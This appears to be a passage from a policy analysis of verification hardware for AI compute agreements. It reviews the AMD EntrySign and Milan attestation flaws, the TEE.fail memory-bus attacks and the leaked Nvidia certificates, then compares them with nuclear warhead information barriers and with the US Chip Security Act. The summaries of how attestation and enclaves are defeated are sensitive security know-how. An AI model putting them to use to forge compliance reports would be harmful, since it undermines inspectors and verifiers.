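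AMD's processors all needed the same CMAC key to check the same patches, so extracting it from one chip was enough to attack the others. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes the Google team's view that such a key would not stay secret forever. The team found that a first-generation Zen processor used an example key that NIST had already published, and that AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. Solar Designer thinks AMD did not realise that the design was safe only if the key stayed secret.

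According to AMD, the flaw affected its EPYC server processors from the first generation to Zen 5. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors in April 2025. An attacker needs administrator rights, but the owner of a chip under a treaty would already have them. When the server maker MiTAC Computing published its advisory, *Security Center* (2025), AMD had received no reports of real attacks.

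The fix took months to reach owners. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, and the two companies announced the flaw on 3 February 2025. About two weeks earlier, the computer maker ASUS had accidentally revealed it by mentioning the fix in its notes for an update to the BIOS, the start-up firmware on a computer's main board. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function and ensures the new check is in place before the main processor can load a patch.

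Computer makers had to put the fix into their own BIOS updates, and owners had to install them. Ubuntu's guide *EntrySign* (April 2026) still covers machines without the update. These machines cannot load microcode in the new format, so they use a compatible release from October 2025 instead and miss any microcode fixes issued since.

### Proving the repair

A machine's owner can read its microcode version directly, but an outsider needs attestation to verify it. AMD's fix raised the version number in SEV-SNP attestation reports, so a customer can refuse to use a server whose report shows a lower one. The first two generations of EPYC processors do not support SEV-SNP, so their owners cannot prove this way that they installed the fix.

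A dishonest owner might run old firmware that reports the new version number. To prevent this, AMD gives each firmware version a different signing key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the chip hashes a permanent root secret repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer versions. On Milan, the third EPYC generation, the repaired firmware is version 24. In simplified form, it gets the secret after 231 rounds, while version 23 gets it after 232. Version 23 would have to reverse a hash to obtain the newer key, which is practically impossible.

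But Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from Milan chips using only software. They ran their own firmware by exploiting a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code, then used a weakness in the protection of the fuses that store the secret. With the root secret, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version. A report from a Milan server therefore no longer proves that its owner has patched EntrySign.

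AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the start-up flaw as a legacy problem that its firmware has blocked since 2021. The block works only while the newer firmware stays installed, and an owner can reinstall an older version because the permanent code has no rollback protection. When Shen and Qin reported the fuse weakness, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack relied on a flaw it had already disclosed. That answer should not reassure a rival government, because updating the firmware does not protect a secret that an owner has already copied.

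### TEE.fail and the problem of physical access

SEV-SNP is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which protects software and data from the operator of the machine. Intel's TEEs are SGX and TDX, and Nvidia's is Confidential Computing. Three attacks from 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, get past TEEs with a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Server processors encrypt what they send to memory, but they encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way each time. An attacker who watches the connection can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secret keys. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this with second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the operating system, but the machine's owner already does. Schneier on Security's *New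 Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the attack time at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts it at about 15 minutes.

The damage differed by maker:

- **Intel:** Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a machine with Intel's highest trust rating. They could then sign false reports for any computer.
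- **Nvidia:** A verifier normally checks an accelerator's report together with one from the server's main processor, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. With a forged Intel report, Chuang and colleagues could pass off a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own and run AI work without any protection. They did not have to extract a key from an Nvidia chip.
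- **AMD:** They recovered signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

The Nvidia result matters most for an AI agreement, because an owner could show inspectors a report from a compliant accelerator while doing forbidden work on another.

Both processor makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in current processors. Intel's older PC design resisted these attacks by varying the encryption, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory, while the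 server version was meant to protect a terabyte.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, defends the makers' view that the new attacks only confirm a known limit, since SEV-SNP relies on whoever houses the hardware not to attack it physically. This is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre, but under a treaty the party housing the chips is the one under inspection. Researchers working on AI verification often accept the same limit. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, a scheme for attesting to properties of AI models on Intel and Nvidia hardware, does not cover attacks on the memory connection or the physical swapping of accelerators.

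Since the attacks, users have started to check who holds a machine as well as what it reports. The Ritual engineer found that every blockchain network that published a response either already required operators to have some form of approval or had added that requirement. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the permanent identity number of each processor it controls. This adds only about five milliseconds to verification. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies.

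Inspectors could issue certificates for chips they had seen installed, since an owner's certificate provides little assurance when the owner is the suspect. The inspectors would then have to keep watching those chips, because the certificate would remain valid even if someone later attached a device to the memory.

AMD has since released firmware patches for a different physical attack as an extra precaution, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) still places that attack outside the threat model.

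### The stolen Nvidia certificates

In early 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and leaked two of its code-signing certificates along with other files. A code-signing certificate links a company's name to a public key, so a computer can check who signed a program. The leak let criminals sign programs as Nvidia, though the certificates were for Windows software, not for the firmware on Nvidia's chips.

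The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. But under Microsoft's rules, Windows still accepted drivers signed with certain certificates issued before 29 July 2015, including the older Nvidia one. Within days, at least two programs that Nvidia had not written appeared in a malware database with Nvidia's signature, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) and Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022).

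In ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022), a security consultant said that Microsoft should soon add the certificates to its revocation list. Until then, administrators could write their own rules to block them.

### Which safeguards would have helped

| Kind of failure | Example | More signatories | Open source | Better enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
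| Wrong cryptography | EntrySign | No | Probably | No |
| Stolen signing key | Nvidia certificates | Yes | No | Only for the signer's key |
| Extracted device key | TEE.fail | No | Not much | Yes |
| Flaw in permanent code | Milan | No | Perhaps, before manufacture | Partly |

Requiring five governments to sign the same CMAC value would not have protected AMD's processors, because a forged patch with that value would have matched all five signatures. Open source would probably have helped more, since a reviewer could have recognised the example key or objected to CMAC, though certifiers have missed serious flaws in code they could read. Sealing the processors would not have kept the key secret, because it had already been published.

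Requiring several signatures is the best defence against a stolen signing key, because a thief would have to steal several keys kept in separate places. Publishing the source code would not stop a thief from signing a malicious version, although a public log might reveal it.

Signatures on firmware offer no protection against TEE.fail, because the attacker reads secrets from a chip that is running approved firmware. Open source would not have helped much either, because researchers already knew that repeated encryption patterns could leak secrets. A secure enclosure around both the processor and its memory would have made the attack much harder, but it would not help if the maker kept copies of the device secrets. Sakurai says that makers know the secrets behind attestation keys, and the Ritual engineer speculates that the US government could legally compel Intel or AMD to hand them over.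 A Chinese verifier would therefore have good reason to insist on watching each device get its key, as flexHEG's monitors would.

Public review before manufacture might have improved Milan's permanent code. Shen and Qin's attack needs only software, so an enclosure would help only if it also kept the owner from rewriting the memory that stores the firmware.

### Revocation and recovery

Revoking a signing key means making chips reject everything signed with it. The chip needs a spare key before the theft, because otherwise the replacement would have to arrive in an update signed with the stolen key, and the thief could send a rival update in the same way. The maker must also re-sign its good firmware with the new key. Leaving exceptions for old signatures has caused problems in Windows.

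An owner who benefits from the stolen key may refuse to install the update that revokes it. Verifiers can then reject attestations from chips that have not updated, provided the old firmware cannot forge the new version's reports. Flaws in replaceable code, such as EntrySign, require the same approach. Any signatory who can block the patch can delay the recovery.

If someone has extracted a device key, verifiers can remove that device from their list of trusted chips. Sakurai points out that an organisation with its own list can do this without waiting for the manufacturer. Noticing the theft is harder, because the forged reports look genuine. A register of chips helps, since verifiers can reject a second machine that uses the same identity. An owner would then need 10,000 keys to fake reports from 10,000 registered processors. Extracting them at 15 minutes each would take about 104 days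 with one set of equipment running continuously, so a register slows a state down but does not stop it.

Some devices can get a new identity. On Intel's processors, a factory reset creates a new identity number, which invalidates ownership certificates for the old one. But the reset does not change the memory encryption, so the owner could repeat the attack. Inspectors would have to supervise the reset and guard the machine afterwards.

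A flaw in read-only code is the hardest to recover from, because no update can remove it. Owners of affected Caliptra chips can block the attack elsewhere in the machine, but blocking an attack cannot restore trust in a Milan chip whose root secret someone has copied, since that secret is permanent and produces the keys for every firmware version. Shen and Qin suggest protecting the fuses against changes and making the keys depend on the firmware's contents as well as its version number, but the fuse protection has to be built into new chips. A verifier who cannot rule out that an owner has extracted the secret would have to replace the existing chips or stop relying on their reports.

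## Nuclear inspection equipment that both sides had to trust

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. A treaty to dismantle warheads would require a state to let foreign inspectors measure its weapons, using equipment in the state's own building. Researchers have worked since the late 1980s on devices that both sides could trust.

If a state declares that a sealed container holds a warhead, gamma rays from the container could help confirm this, because their energies depend on the materials inside. But a full measurement would also reveal details of the warhead's design, which nuclear states keep secret and, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, must not share with states that have no nuclear weapons. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, compares it with criteria both sides have agreed on, and shows only a green or red light. *Information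 Barriers* (Close, MacArthur and Nicholas, 2001) dates the term to the late 1990s, although the idea is older.

The barrier also hides any evidence that the device has not been rigged. Princeton researcher Alexander Glaser points out in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that if you own the weapon, build the machine and control the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light". The owner of a sealed AI chip that reports only "under the cap" would be in much the same position.

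### Certification and authentication

In arms control, the host is the state that owns the warhead. Certification is the host's check that the equipment reveals nothing sensitive, and is unrelated to Common Criteria certificates. Authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it to give false results. For enforcement hardware, certification corresponds to the fear of surveillance and authentication to the fear of faked compliance.

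Each check is fairly easy alone. But according to MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, both sides want to be the last to examine the device in private. An inspector who had it last could hide a transmitter in it, and a host who had it last could add a hidden switch. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) warns that ordinary testing will not find such a switch, because the switch lets the device work properly in tests and changes the results only in real use. The inspector also cannot take the device apart after it has measured a real warhead, because it may then contain secrets.

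One way out is random selection, which MacArthur and his colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, combine with joint design:

1. The two sides design the device together, and each keeps a reference copy.
2. The host checks several identical copies for leaks.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
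4. The inspector takes the second copy apart at home, with no time limit.
5. Both sides test the first copy at the host's site and then use it.

Suppose there are five copies and the host has secretly altered two. The host escapes detection if the inspector uses an altered copy and takes home a clean one, which has a probability of 2/5 × 3/4, or 30%. Altering three copies gives the same 30%, and any other number gives less. The host therefore has a good chance of cheating successfully once, but only a 9% chance of doing so twice with fresh sets of copies. Both figures assume that the inspector can recognise an altered copy.

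*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) cautions that this only changes the problem. The inspector gains time and privacy to examine a copy, but must now be sure that nobody has altered either copy since the selection. That is hard when one copy is in the host's building, far from the border.

Tolk adds a precaution he calls "blind buys". The inspectors buy processors, memory chips and even compilers anonymously, so that a hostile supplier doesn't know which ones to tamper with. Ideally they buy enough processors for the whole life of the treaty at once, from a single production lot.

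### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, started the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its secret properties. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* describes their method, in which a device behind an information barrier checks three attributes: the presence of plutonium, its mix of isotopes, and its mass.

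The equipment was complex. An American system built to support the initiative checked six attributes and used five computers, four to collect data and one to combine it. A later American system ran a version of Windows XP, which no inspector could have fully audited.

The initiative ended in 2002 for political reasons, before anyone had to decide whether the equipment was good enough. Rockwood says in a conference abstract on the legal side of the project that the parties negotiated a model agreement between 1999 and 2001. In another abstract, Shea says that elections then brought in new leaders in both countries, who decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists continued to develop the three-attribute device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but MacArthur and colleagues say that the project only explored some of the issues of joint development and was not truly joint.

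### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway made a more serious attempt at joint design. From 2007, their experts worked together on an information barrier, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had tried this. The project's 2010 working paper, *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative*, describes the result. A germanium detector measures the gamma rays, and a battery-powered electronic unit checks whether they match the declared material, shows a green or red light, and deletes the data. Each country built a prototype from the same design.

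The builders used standard commercial parts and divided the unit into modules. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any module and can then examine the one removed. Even after a measurement, the inspector could in principle examine every module except the one that processed the data. The final version used a simple 8-bit processor, and the team published its circuit diagrams and software. They wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Assembly code is much closer to what the processor runs.

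In June 2009, the team tested the first prototypes in a week-long exercise in Norway. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania". Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The information barrier gave the right answer all four times. The inspectors also put seals on containers and doors. Because the host supplied the seals, the inspectors added glitter in glue to each one and photographed the random pattern. They later compared it with a new photograph to check that nobody had swapped the seal. Some seals peeled off the painted walls.

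The inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the declared bomb through the whole process. But they had not authenticated the host's equipment, because the exercise assumed that both sides had approved it beforehand. They also had no way to confirm that the object was a bomb of the declared type in the first place, a difficulty specialists call the initialisation problem.

A second exercise, held at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went less well. Britain was the host and Norway the inspector, and the planners told the host to put security first. The UK-Norway Initiative's slides, *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012), report that the inspectors chose at random which of the host's seals to use, and the host's staff then attached them. The random choice partly made up for the host having supplied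 the seals. But the host would not explain how the container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals would work on it. They completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results.

One exercise therefore used random selection, but only for seals. The Los Alamos researchers proposed that inspectors choose between several copies of the information barrier and take one apart, but neither exercise did this.

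The two exercises suggest that much of the confidence in 2009 came from having a helpful host. The 2015 working paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* warns that inspectors who get on well with their hosts can mistake trust in the people for confidence in the process. Britain and Norway are close allies, so the exercises were a mild test of equipment meant for use between rivals.

In 2012, the team used the information barrier on plutonium samples at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, to check whether the ratio of two isotopes was above a threshold. They then improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014, but still described the barrier as a research tool. Norwegian researchers reanalysed the data in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019). They reported preliminary evidence of discrepancies in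 how the software fitted the measurements, and said that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Joint design had not prevented these weaknesses, but publishing the method helped others find them, as with Caliptra.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser (2019) reported in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no information barrier had yet satisfied both a host and an inspector. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics, and built a prototype around an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s.

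They chose the 6502 partly because it is simple. It has 4,237 transistors and usually runs at one million cycles a second, which leaves little room for hidden functions. Its features are about eight micrometres across, large enough to see through an ordinary microscope, and hobbyists have worked out the complete circuit from photographs. The processor's age also helps, because nobody designing a chip for home computers in the 1970s could have planned a backdoor for a warhead detector that did not yet exist.

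The prototype compares each object with a template, which is a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then calculates how far the counts differ from the template:

χ² = Σ (*M*<sub>i</sub> − *T*<sub>i</sub>)² / *T*<sub>i</sub>

Here *M*<sub>i</sub> is the measured count in bin *i* and *T*<sub>i</sub> is the template's count. If the template has 20,000 counts in a bin and the measurement has 20,600, that bin adds 600² / 20,000, or 18, to the total. The object passes if the total is below a threshold, which Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set at 100.

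They tested the equipment with a cobalt source as the genuine object and the same source plus a little radioactive caesium as the fake. The equipment clearly distinguished the two in 150 measurements of each. Its program is only about 4,000 bytes, so an inspector could read all of it.

The prototype also contains two new circuit cards, which Kütt and Glaser designed to power the detector and digitise its signals, and a host could try to hide a switch in them. A company still makes the 6502, so an inspector would have to confirm that a particular chip is old or has the original circuit. Kütt and Glaser suggested X-ray microscopy or some way of dating the parts, but had not yet tried either. The template is another difficulty, because the device has to store secret information about a real warhead.

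### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in AI systems in advance. This is a strong objection to a treaty about what AI models can do, but a weaker one to a cap on the number of computing operations used in training, because those can be counted.

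A device that counts operations would be easier to test than a warhead detector. A realistic test of the detector needs kilograms of plutonium or uranium that belong to the host and stay at its site. Anyone can run a calculation with a known number of operations on an AI chip and check whether the guarantee processor reports the right number, although a processor with a hidden switch could still pass this test.

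A dismantlement treaty might need only a few inspection devices, since inspectors can measure one container at a time, whereas there are about 20 million frontier AI chips. Mass production makes random selection more powerful, because inspectors can destroy hundreds of chips instead of one copy out of five. But keeping track of the rest is much harder, because two teams can watch one detector in a room for a week, but not a million chips in data centres.

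The comparison is weakest on simplicity. An H100 has almost 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502, and even Caliptra has roughly 1,500 times as many. A 6502 would also be too slow to serve as the guarantee processor. An H100's link towards the wider network carries up to 128 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, which is 128,000 bytes for every clock cycle of the 6502. A vintage chip might manage a small, slow job, such as counting the approvers' votes on an update, but it could not monitor the AI chip's data.

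The argument from age is also hard to reuse, because any processor fast enough for the job is recent and chipmakers already know that governments want to monitor AI chips. Blind buys of ordinary FPGAs could provide some of the same protection, since the manufacturer would not know which of its many customers was building guarantee processors. However, orders for a million FPGAs would be difficult to disguise.

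An information barrier works for a few minutes while both sides watch, but a guarantee processor would run for years in its owner's building. Inspectors would therefore want to take some processors out of service and dismantle them, and owners would object if the processors contained secrets. The Los Alamos researchers recommend that no part of a measuring device keep sensitive data once the power is off. FlexHEG's designers should copy this rule. If a guarantee processor held only its own keys when switched off, and opening the enclosure erased them, the owner would have much less reason to refuse to let a foreign laboratory examine it.

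Updates are another major difference. An information barrier has one fixed task, and Kütt and Glaser even considered storing its program on punched cards. But the British and Norwegian team had to revise their analysis after testing it on real plutonium. AI chips would need security patches and new rules throughout their lives, and inspectors would have to authenticate the firmware again each time.

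A newer American design offers one way to divide that work. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack et al., 2024) proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supply its firmware. If this were applied to AI, each rival would write the firmware for the other's chips, much as flexHEG's designers suggest that each bloc could build the other's enclosures. Each rival would then have a strong reason to keep the rules strict. The chips' owner would have to check the firmware for surveillance functions and off switches, and the rival that wrote it would still have to trust the owner's hardware to run it faithfully.

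### The case for optimism

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews the wider record of nuclear verification and is fairly optimistic. The strongest systems for monitoring civilian nuclear material, missiles and nuclear tests have had no known major failures, and they caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker systems did fail. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the IAEA's early inspections, which concentrated on sites that states had declared. Baker also estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

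This record provides little evidence about equipment like the information barrier. Missile inspectors mostly made simple measurements. The IAEA normally designs its own instruments and lets the host check them, which works because the material is not secret. Baker's conclusion also depends on someone first developing private, secure and affordable ways to inspect AI chips. Nuclear arms control never fully solved the equivalent problem for warheads.

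Baker's advice to start with a limited system is more directly useful. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Rival states could begin with a few data centres that do no military work and test whether their inspectors can authenticate the hardware there.

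In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate that after about five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on data-centre computing, even rules covering secret military work. One of their schemes would put narrow-purpose verification hardware into data centres and add a jointly verified data centre. That data centre would in effect be a very large information barrier, because it could run calculations on sensitive data without revealing the data.

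Three decades of work produced no accepted device for inspecting warheads, which makes five years seem short. But no treaty ever required such a device, so governments had little reason to spend heavily on it or to settle for one that was good enough. A signed AI agreement with a deadline would give them reason to do both. The agreement would not make the hardware simpler, though, and a narrow purpose helps only if the designers resist adding functions. The British and Norwegian team found that even their small detector grew more complex with each new requirement.

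## Nvidia's chips between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are already disputing a much simpler form of enforcement hardware, which only has to show what country an AI chip is in. No treaty calls for it, but members of the US Congress want it because smugglers keep getting Nvidia's chips into China. Chinese officials suspect that American chips can track their owners or shut down on command, and Nvidia wants to keep customers who share that suspicion.

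### A bill, a summons and a denial

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a companion bill six days later. The act would require a location check on advanced chips under export control, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Representative John Moolenaar, a supporter, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that the technology "already exists".

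That July, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a weaker accelerator Nvidia had made for China to comply with US export limits. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and a remote shutdown function in Nvidia's chips. The quoted passage does not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

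Nvidia answered, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It also argued against building such controls in future, and compared them to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to obtain users' keys. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia sees backdoors and location tracking as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers lose trust in it. They are technically different, because a chip's location can be checked by timing its replies, which requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

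Washington then made Nvidia's position harder. In August, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cited a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. The devices were not part of the chips' circuits, but a foreign buyer might reasonably wonder what else was hidden in the shipments.

In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow exports to China of the H200, the generation just before Blackwell. The limits on purchases have since come from Beijing. In January, Reuters reported that China would let three of its largest technology companies buy H200s, according to the Washington Examiner (2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to another Reuters report cited in *Where Are the Chips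 Now?* (Crawford, 2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each.

Security fears are probably not the only reason for these limits. Reuters described Beijing as balancing its need for AI chips against its support for Chinese chipmakers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found no sign that H200 sales had changed China's push to make its own chips. A chip that Chinese engineers could inspect completely would remove one objection, but Beijing might still restrict it to protect domestic companies.

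### What the bill would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

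The revised bill does not insist on location software. Every covered chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism", and the Commerce Department would decide which kinds were acceptable. The options are:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic assurances from a company that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks based on timed signals, or "pings";
- another method that Commerce considers reliable.

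The bill calls the company's assurances "attestations", but they are statements by people, not by devices.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the March deadlines with those in the original bill:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
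| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce may require them within two years of its assessment |

If the president signed the March version in December 2026, chips would need a basic mechanism by December 2027, but stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived.

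In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a softer version to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let Commerce decide whether to impose the duty to report suspected diversion. The department could also waive any requirement that unduly harmed American competitiveness, if several other conditions were met. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, limits on where a chip will run, or physical changes to hardware for location checks, but a suspicious foreign buyer would notice that it doesn't prohibit Commerce from requiring them either.

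Beijing condemned the plan to add this and two other chip measures to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the measures. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

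House Republicans released the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it would introduce new requirements for businesses to track their chips and ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the negotiated text includes the Chip Security Act. On 9 December the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

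### What Fleet Intelligence can show

Nvidia already has software that could become one of the permitted mechanisms. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. Operators install an agent program on the machines they want to enrol. The agent sends Nvidia's servers performance data, time stamps and IP addresses (which identify a machine's internet connection), according to Parameter's *Can New Tracking Software End the $160 Million Smuggling Crisis?*. The delay in these exchanges also gives a rough idea of where a chip is (Szkutak, 2025, *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*).

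Only the customer can switch the service on. Nvidia describes it as "read-only telemetry" and denies that it can disable a chip. When Nvidia announced the service, it said it planned to publish the agent's source code. That would let customers see what the agent collects, but not what Nvidia's servers do with the data or what the closed firmware underneath can do.

An IP address is weak evidence of a chip's location, because the owner can route traffic through another country. Timing is better evidence, because the owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, at about 1,900 kilometres. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from the border. A server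 there would need the reply in less than a millisecond, including the time the chip took to compute the signature.

A slow reply proves very little, since a congested network may have caused it. A missing reply proves even less while enrolment is voluntary, because a smuggler would not install the agent and Nvidia would have no reason to treat that chip differently from millions of others that honest owners had never enrolled. A missing reply would be suspicious only if the law required every exported chip to report and someone kept a register of those chips.

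An owner who extracted the chip's private key could also keep the key on a machine in Singapore and send the chip to Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. This might close the loophole without hardware changes, which the June amendment avoids.

### "Yeah, of course we can do this"

The chip industry has opposed mandatory tracking from the start. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026, the association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

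Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account on 12 November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

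Foster's account is plausible, though it comes from one supporter of the bill. Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can collect the necessary data. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes already run on H100s.

The two sides may also be talking about different tasks. Locating a cooperative customer's chips with software is clearly feasible. Doing so for millions of chips in dozens of countries, when some owners want to defeat the software, is much harder, and nobody has tried it. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the industry's demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" is circular, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. A trial with a few large cloud companies would be a sensible way around this problem.

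### Smuggling losses and what tracking could recover

The case for tracking chips begins with the amount of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. The true number is uncertain because researchers have to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Changing that guess from half to a tenth makes the estimate five times as large.

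Trade records give some independent support for claims of smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Countries' records often differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is large. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other routes, including purchases by Chinese universities. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also changed his account. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he testified to the Senate that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

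The current system struggles to stop this. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Investigators at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau rely on trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers abroad, but the chips may be gone by the time they visit.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the best independent assessment of tracking. It judges five kinds of method by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed pings pass. It also simulates more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections never detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. It recommends pings as the main method, with inspectors following up suspicious results.

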